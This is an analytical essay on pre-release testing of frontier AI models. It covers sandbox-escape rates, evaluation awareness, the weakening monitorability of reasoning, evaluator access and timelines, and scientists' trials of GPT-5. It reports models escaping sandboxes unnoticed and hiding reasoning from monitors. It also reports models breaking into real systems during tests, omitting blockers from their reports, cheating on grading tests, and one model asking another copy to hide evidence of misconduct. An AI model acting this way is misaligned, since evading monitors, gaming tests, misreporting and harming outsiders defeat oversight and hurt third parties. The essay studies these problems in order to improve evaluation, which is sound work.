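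The 3.1% rate comes from scenarios that Anthropic built to include a way out. Most everyday work offers no such opening, so the rate doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of 3% of its ordinary tasks. But a widely used model does an enormous number of tasks. Suppose it does 100 million and one in 100,000 contains a similar gap. That makes 1,000 openings, and at a rate of 3.1% the model would use about 31 of them. The harm would depend on what the model reached, but a harmless file and an administrator's password count equally toward the rate.

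The rate measures what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to leave. AISI instead measured how well models could get out unnoticed when told to try. A second AI program watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of runs. When it did try to leave the weakest simulated sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Counting refusals, about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape.

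Together, the two tests suggest that the model rarely escapes its sandbox unless told to and often refuses even then, but is much better at escaping than its predecessors when it agrees. Its restraint is good news as long as it holds up outside the test. AISI's result also has limits, since the sandboxes were simulated, the model had no safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI also tested an even newer model, code-named DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but did not disclose who had made it.

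### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so testers can wrongly conclude that it always behaves well. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model can write in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test, or it can recognise one without writing anything, in which case researchers have to look for signs in its internal activity.

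Anthropic ran an automated audit that put Mythos 5.2 through many situations. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a definite choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

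These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post credits Anthropic with measuring the problem, but reasonably objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether suspicion of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. By Anthropic's own definition, that suspicion affected the model's behavior in 43% of transcripts.

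AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a prerelease version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's lower figure of 43%, because AISI counted cases where the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted cases where that thought was connected to a choice. A model can consider the possibility without changing what it does. The two groups also used different scenarios, and some test scenarios are much easier to recognise than others.

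How much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior matters more than how often the model suspects one. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and breaks out of its sandbox in 3.1% of all scenarios. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, it must break out in more than three quarters of the remaining 4%. If suspicion has no effect, it breaks out in just 3.1% of them. We may therefore learn little from a low overall rate when the model nearly always suspects a test. The 96% comes from AISI's test and the 3.1% from Anthropic's, so this is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

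A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that can convince itself of this during a test can also do so in real use.

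Developers could at least publish how often a model misbehaved when it suspected a test and how often when it did not. The comparison would be rough, since the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the ones that most tempt the model to misbehave, but it would be better than no estimate. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and the comparison would directly check whether it does. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its argument on misalignment.

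### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month as Mythos 5.2 and found some of the same problems in testing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that Astra and a companion model, Sol, scored about the same as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked them. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

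An omission like this could matter more to most customers than a sandbox escape, even though it sounds minor by comparison. Someone who asks for an analysis of five files and gets a confident answer based on four has no reason to check. The fix applies to only one product, so a developer who uses the model in other software may not get the same instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes in another review. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper on what developers should publish about their models' written reasoning, quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra had already shown "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor it through its reasoning.

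AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was an estimated 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

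*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, says that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

It is hard to say which company's model did better, because each company uses its own tests and thresholds, and OpenAI reports nothing that corresponds to Anthropic's 3.1%. The tests also change. On 22 September, less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note to that model's system card saying it had updated some of the alignment tests, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. Retesting the older model is good practice, because otherwise a later model's scores could not be compared with it. An outside body such as AISI can give the same test to both companies' models, which is a strong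 practical argument for giving it access before release.

### What internal use showed

Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.2 for real work long before its release. The company says that during this period the model helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. A fixed test would have shown almost none of this, because whoever writes a test must already have the answer or a way to mark it. However, the list contains only successes because it comes from a launch announcement.

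In its August report, Anthropic argues that a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model is more likely to come from the company's internal use than from customers' use.

Testing itself caused some of the damage in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the system connected to the open internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

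Anthropic missed the fourth case, a break-in, when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. Staff found it in August while collecting material that METR had requested, before METR had read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

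In August Anthropic also added a program that monitors its tests as they run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program looks for a model that is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly online. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests on unreleased models. In tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. It did find several sandboxes that staff had set up incorrectly, and models had exploited these mistakes without compromising anything outside.

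In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

One of the models involved was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had been on sale since 2025. In July it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. But Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". That criticism seems fair, since nobody at the police department had agreed to take part in an AI company's test.

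Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders better than a monitor that has to recognise each bad action in time. But it also makes the tests harder to make realistic, because much of what people now ask of these models involves real websites, which testers now have to imitate. A model can probably recognise a test more easily from an imitation of a police website than from the real one.

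## Specialist evaluators working to a launch date

METR, Apollo Research and a few similar organisations specialise in testing AI models, and some large developers now regularly give them access before a release. These evaluators have already run their test suites on earlier models, so they can show how a new one compares, but they often get only a week or two with it.

### What the specialists measure

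METR's name for the length of task a model can handle alone is the *time horizon*. To measure it, METR gives the model a set of software tasks and works out how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, if a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of completing it is

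1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of four hours and k equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Apollo looks for *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its researchers set up situations where deception would help the model reach a goal. They then check its actions and, if the developer lets them, its written reasoning. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology, and Irregular tests their ability to hack.

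### Three forms of outside assessment

In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI divides the work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders apply their own methods to the model. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI arranged independent evaluations of long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning for laboratory work, and hacking. It gave the evaluators early checkpoints and some of its own results. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning directly, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

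In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have open weights, so anyone can download and retrain them. To estimate the worst that could happen, OpenAI retrained them to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It then spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and records of the models' behaviour. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published a list of the ones it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

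METR did similar work for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a report in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised version received on 3 March. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Reviewers who start after a release have no launch deadline, but their findings come too late to affect that release.

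In one example of probing by subject-matter experts, OpenAI's biology panel tried ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI used the panel's scores to check its claims about how much the models would help a novice. These scores are informed opinions, and they are most useful where nobody has written a good test.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the final checkpoint, which avoids the usual doubt about whether the evaluators and the public had the same model. It also had access to the raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one with weakened safeguards. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of models in use inside four companies. The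 summary does not give the number of days METR had for the evaluation.

METR started to measure Sol's time horizon and ran into a problem. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

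| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

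METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it looks, because METR's own test produced no usable number and METR relied partly on OpenAI's scores instead.

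OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use of Sol, including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

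This makes some sense, but it means that a model's visible misconduct counts partly in the developer's favour, while a clean record might count against the developer. To tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, an evaluator has to examine the company's training and monitoring. METR says nobody can do this in a traditional evaluation before release.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

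The GPT-5 evaluation a year earlier had similar terms. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had left out of that report, including details of a checklist OpenAI had answered and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of the omissions affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though its reputation would suffer if a former employee or a leaked draft contradicted it.

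### Levels of access

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They then propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the reasoning, switch filters off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), safeguards and how well they work, general statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
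| AL2 | Fine-tune the model, see the probabilities of its words and the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests, the settings it uses in its products | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Read and change the model's internal activity, fine-tune it towards any objective | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when a release depends on the result or the model is a step change.

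AL2 can greatly reduce the number of requests an evaluator needs to detect a rare dangerous answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send requests needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but one who can see the model's probabilities can read the 1-in-10,000 chance from a single request. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

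AL2 would also have given ARC the fine-tuning it lacked when it tested GPT-4. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 safely. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried AL3's deeper access on a model whose weights were secret.

By this scale, METR's access to Sol itself was roughly AL1, although OpenAI's reports of internal incidents went beyond the information AL1 requires. Companies also differ in what they show the same evaluator. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, they could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of GPT-5. A GPT-5 result in such a study deserves less confidence, because a model's reasoning may be the only sign that it suspected a test or considered cheating.

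### How long the evaluators get

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which considers it appropriate for most serious risks and methods of testing. Michael Chen collected the periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*:

| Model and launch | Outside testers | Disclosed period |
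|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruitment began 7 months before launch; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red team | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
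| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
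| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Chen had Claude do the research and checked only some of it. He advises anyone who needs verified figures to go to the original documents. He included only models with a stated or approximate period, so the list may not represent the industry. The versions tested may also have differed from those released. An evaluator who got access seven days before a launch may not have had all seven days to work.

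Even with these caveats, nearly all the specialists' periods fall well short of 20 business days. GPT-5 comes closest. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the launch on 7 August, although its evaluation took only three weeks. The listed periods show no trend toward getting longer.

A company also needs time to act on the findings. METR sent OpenAI preliminary results for GPT-5 six days before the launch, and its evaluation of the o1 models ended three days before their launch. That may be enough time to postpone an announcement, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

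Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer testing has a drawback besides delay. A model can change a lot in 20 business days, so evaluators who start early may describe a version that nobody will use. A sensible compromise would be to give them an early checkpoint for the slow work and the final one for a few days of repeat tests.

### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that AI companies hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but it seemed to have had no special access since. He found one recent case of a company sharing an unreleased model with a specialist evaluator, when Google DeepMind gave the British institute minimal access. He later added the outside groups that had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro.

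METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists its model evaluations, supports his account of that period. METR's report on GPT-4o is dated August 2024, almost three months after the launch. In September 2024 METR began publishing some reports on launch day, starting with o1-preview. It worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on six more reports in 2025 and on two in the first nine months of 2026.

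So Stein-Perlman's main complaint is out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic. His demand for deeper access than ordinary users get has been partly met, since evaluators now often see a model's reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards. It would still be useful to adopt his suggested rule that, for each safeguard, a company should either switch it off for the evaluators or argue explicitly that users will not be able to get round it.

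The work has also changed. Besides those two evaluations, METR's *Updates* lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments between March and early November 2026, most of which had no launch date to meet.

### Five hundred hours and ten thousand

Stein-Perlman also objected to companies that treated red teaming by individual experts as a substitute for specialist evaluation. He estimated that each expert typically spent about ten hours on a model, while specialists had spent roughly 10,000 hours developing their test suites.

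Fifty experts working ten hours each contribute 500 hours, about three months' work for one person. The suite took five years of work, or 20 times as much, but the specialists can reuse it. If they run it on 20 models, its development comes to 500 hours per model, the same as the experts' time.

The two kinds of work find different things. A suite can measure how often a model does something and compare it with other models. METR could say that Sol cheated more than other public models because METR had given them similar tasks and kept records. Fifty experts chatting with Sol about their own fields would probably never have given it a programming task with hidden tests. If one of them had noticed a trick, nobody would have known whether it was typical.

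Open exploration finds problems that nobody thought to test for, such as GPT-4 making things up more often in Farsi. A programmer who spent 10,000 hours on software tasks would not have discovered this. It makes sense to explore first and then write tests for the problems found.

A short deadline limits the specialists to tests they have already built. Five evaluators working 40 hours each put in 200 hours a week, which is 2% of the time Stein-Perlman thought it took to develop a suite of tests. If a new model's behavior makes the old tests uninformative, the specialists cannot replace them in time.

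Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card passage that Chen quotes, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment.

### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because an evaluator who can examine a model closely may also be able to steal it, damage it or learn how to copy it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to map these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The project, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all.

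Their matrix compares eight kinds of access with eight risks. They rate a combination as high when the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. The table below shows the high ratings, along with some of the controls they recommend:

| Risk | Access rated high | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Reading its internals, including weights | Secure computers from which nothing can be exported, logs of every session |
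| Loss of trade secrets that would help a rival build a similar model | Training data | Access only to what the test requires, a ban on keeping outputs to train another model |
| Tampering | Changing the model's internals | No separate entry |
| Getting round safeguards | Sending requests, changing internals | Isolated fine-tuning, an agreed procedure for reporting weaknesses |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Changing internals | Vetting of evaluators, prompt reports of dangerous abilities |
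| Accidental exposure | Reading internals, training data, test results | Security training, software that detects leaks, a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen passwords or keys | The computers that run the model | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, monitoring for unusual use |
| Access that continues after the test | Changing internals, connected tools, the computers that run the model | Automatic expiry, a checklist for closing accounts |

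Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, so it is strange that their list of controls has no entry for tampering. Isolated fine-tuning, which they list under safeguards, would help because evaluators would work on a separate copy that the company deletes afterwards, so their changes couldn't reach customers.

They also borrow the three levels of access from Charnock and colleagues but define them differently. They put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put them in AL1. A company that promised AL1 could therefore either show the reasoning or withhold it, and cite one of the two papers in support.

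The paper calls its ratings indicative, and many of its examples come from settings other than evaluation. One is OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its own models on answers from OpenAI's models. That allegation involved the ordinary service, which any customer can use, so an evaluator who only sends requests adds little to this risk except a few weeks' head start.

Their most relevant example is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the model's weights, which then ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against giving out weights, but a much weaker one against letting evaluators use a model that stays on the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies can provide even deep access that way.

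Evaluators attract attackers, however. In February 2026, METR described precautions that go beyond code names. It makes a secret copy of its analysis code for each evaluation, and new staff practise answering awkward questions about confidential work. Within three months, METR had two security incidents, which it later described in detail (METR, 2026).

In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, using an app that an AI had helped write. A flaw in the app switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models on about $600,000 worth of credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange errors from testing unreleased models.

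In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly looking for access to advanced models. At the same time, a flaw in METR's website let anyone who knew how to exploit it access unpublished test data. The data was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive material. An independent security researcher reported the flaw and received a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

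Neither incident involved the deep access that worries developers most. The causes were a stolen key and an accidental exposure. METR adopted mostly routine remedies, such as spending alerts, a review before researchers put apps online, and separate computers for public websites. It also hired a head of security. The March attack shows that separating sensitive work can limit damage, because the researcher had no access to unreleased models. Developers could reasonably require such measures before they share a model, and could help small evaluators pay for them.

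RUSI's matrix covers harm by people but not harm that the model does by itself, which caused more trouble in 2026. OpenAI reports that on 28 July the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models and contained the problem within about an hour. The next day, Irregular told OpenAI that some of Irregular's hacking exercises had been connected to the internet by mistake. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), the fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. A developer that gives evaluators a capable hacking model without safeguards should check their test environment as carefully as it checks their passwords.

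### Borrowed credibility

Critics can also argue that a brief evaluation does more for the company's reputation than for safety. A customer who learns that METR or Apollo tested a model may assume that they approved it, when they had only a week, an early version and no power to stop the release. The company can mention the outside test in its system card whether or not the test could have found anything serious.

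METR largely agrees about the limits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it audits anyone or provides meaningful oversight. METR repeats this point in its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol and advises readers not to rely on the summary for formal accountability. In January 2025, METR argued in a post that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because it comes too late to cover internal use.

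These disclaimers are honest, but most people who hear about an evaluation will never read them. METR's better defence is that these are trial arrangements, and that OpenAI would probably find it harder to experiment with sharing reasoning and internal incidents if every exchange were part of a formal inspection. METR's access in 2026 was much better than ARC's in 2022, which suggests that the informal approach has had some success.

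METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and says it is funded by donations. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and the stolen credits give some idea of what that can be worth. Money is probably a weaker pressure than the risk that a company may not invite back an evaluator who embarrasses it. METR's blunt account of Sol's cheating suggests that it can resist this pressure, at least when the company has agreed to let the facts be made public.

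Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 is the best available answer to the objection, because it kept Anthropic from publishing a reassurance that the evidence could not support. Anthropic deserves some credit for printing the refusal in its system card. Other evaluators could make refusing easier by agreeing not to give a verdict without a minimum testing period. Companies could also state beside every outside result how long the evaluators had, which version they tested, and who could veto the text.

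## Scientists given early models or unpublished results

Evaluators such as METR mostly test models on tasks that people already know how to mark. Research is harder to test because someone has to know which problems are open and recognise a correct new answer. AI companies have asked mathematicians and other scientists to help, at first by writing harder questions and later by working with the models or checking their output. Sometimes the experts see only the finished result, not the model.

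### Two scores for o3

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it and signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or enter them into online editors. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that most of the mathematicians expected Epoch to keep the answers private and run every test itself.

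OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the benchmark was announced in November, but got permission only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

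Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post, saying the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from. Epoch said in a statement that it could have told contributors an AI company was paying. Besiroglu said some of them were told this, but not the company's name. Many of the mathematicians were therefore keeping the problems from AI companies without knowing that one of those companies owned the problems.

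OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor asked how anyone could check. Other readers pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running it on many small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score. One reader still thought the benchmark did more good than harm, because it helped the public learn how capable the models were. That view is reasonable, but the contributors should have been able to decide whether they agreed.

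OpenAI announced in December that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder. The public could not use o3 yet, and Epoch had not tested it. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that he personally believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch published its own score of about 10% two days later.

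This gap is weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because a model that had memorised most of them would probably have scored far above 25%. Epoch, quoted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), suggested that OpenAI might instead have used better software around the model, given it more computing time, or run a different set of problems. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and Epoch used a later version with 290.

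The later set of problems probably included the earlier one. If so, the different problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 additional problems, it would have scored about 16% on the full 290.

Computing time probably explains much of the rest. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Gülen (2025) notes that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

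ARC Prize, which runs a separate reasoning test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the prerelease o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different version. In a post quoted by BusinessGhana, ARC Prize added that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested.

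So both FrontierMath scores were probably accurate, but OpenAI used the higher one to promote an unreleased model, and it did not later sell the model at the setting that produced that score.

### Scientists using GPT-5

In 2025 OpenAI collected accounts from scientists who had used GPT-5 in their own research. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes about a dozen cases from mathematics, physics, biology and other fields. Seven of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, including Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the *Sparks* study of GPT-4 at Microsoft.

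This was not an early-access programme in the usual sense. Bubeck and colleagues name no outside scientist who used GPT-5 before its release on 7 August 2025, and the experiments they give dates for took place on 20 August or later that month. Christian Coester, a computer scientist, used the University of Oxford's ordinary licence, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers had had the more powerful GPT-5 Pro for only a few days when he wrote his account. But OpenAI's own staff also used unreleased models and special research software.

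In one experiment, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method of finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper examined which step sizes guarantee that no step lowers the function by more than the previous step did. It proved that step sizes up to 1/L always meet this condition and that any above 1.75/L can fail, where L is an upper limit on how quickly the slope can change.

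After 17 minutes, GPT-5 Pro produced a proof that 1.5/L is safe. If D₁ is the drop at one step, D₂ the drop at the next, and c the change in the slope between them, the proof shows that

D₁ − D₂ ≥ (1.5/L − η) × c²

The right-hand side cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so the second drop is never larger than the first. A second version of the paper, which GPT-5 had not seen, had already reached 1.75/L. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, derived 1.75/L without seeing even the first version. Only OpenAI could repeat its internal models' result, though any subscriber could try to repeat GPT-5's.

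The project set out to collect cases in which GPT-5 had helped, so it cannot show how often the model wastes scientists' time. Some participants explained how they chose their problems. Bubeck had tried no other paper before the one on gradient descent. He and two colleagues failed on a few problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5, running in their research software, then solved an open problem about networks.

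The closest thing to a success rate comes from a literature search. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 about every problem marked as open on a website of Erdős's problems, which listed 685 open problems at the end of October 2025. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten and notable partial progress on ten more. Most of the others probably had no published solution.

The participants were frank about failures. GPT-5 Pro's first answer to the physicist Alex Lupsasca was that an equation for waves around a black hole had no interesting symmetries, which was wrong. He gave a fresh copy of the model an easier version of the equation, and it then solved the original correctly. Lupsasca had already published the correct answer that year, so he had more reason to try again than a scientist who didn't know it.

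Brian Spears, who works on nuclear fusion at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote that the model covered up numerical problems with "duct tape" and declared success when its results were still noise. But he thought it had done six person-months of work in six hours, which he called a speedup of about 1,000 times. At 160 working hours a month, the speedup is 160 times, which is still remarkable if his estimate of six person-months is right.

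The scientists mostly checked their own cases. Coester found that one step of a GPT-5 proof was wrong and replaced it with a correct argument. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, asked GPT-5 Pro to predict how a brief treatment with a particular compound would affect immune cells' ability to kill cancer cells. It predicted an improvement, which his laboratory had already found but not published. As in Kohane's test with an unpublished gene, the model could not have read the answer but might have guessed it. Bubeck and colleagues describe no separate panel of referees, but they published links to many of the conversations so that others could examine them.

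Scientists sometimes had to check where a proof came from as well as whether it was correct. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several bad arguments, including an invented discussion on a website, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without citing the source.

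### Sharing a proof and keeping the model

In May 2026 OpenAI had outside mathematicians judge a proof without giving them the model that wrote it. The proof concerns a problem from 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

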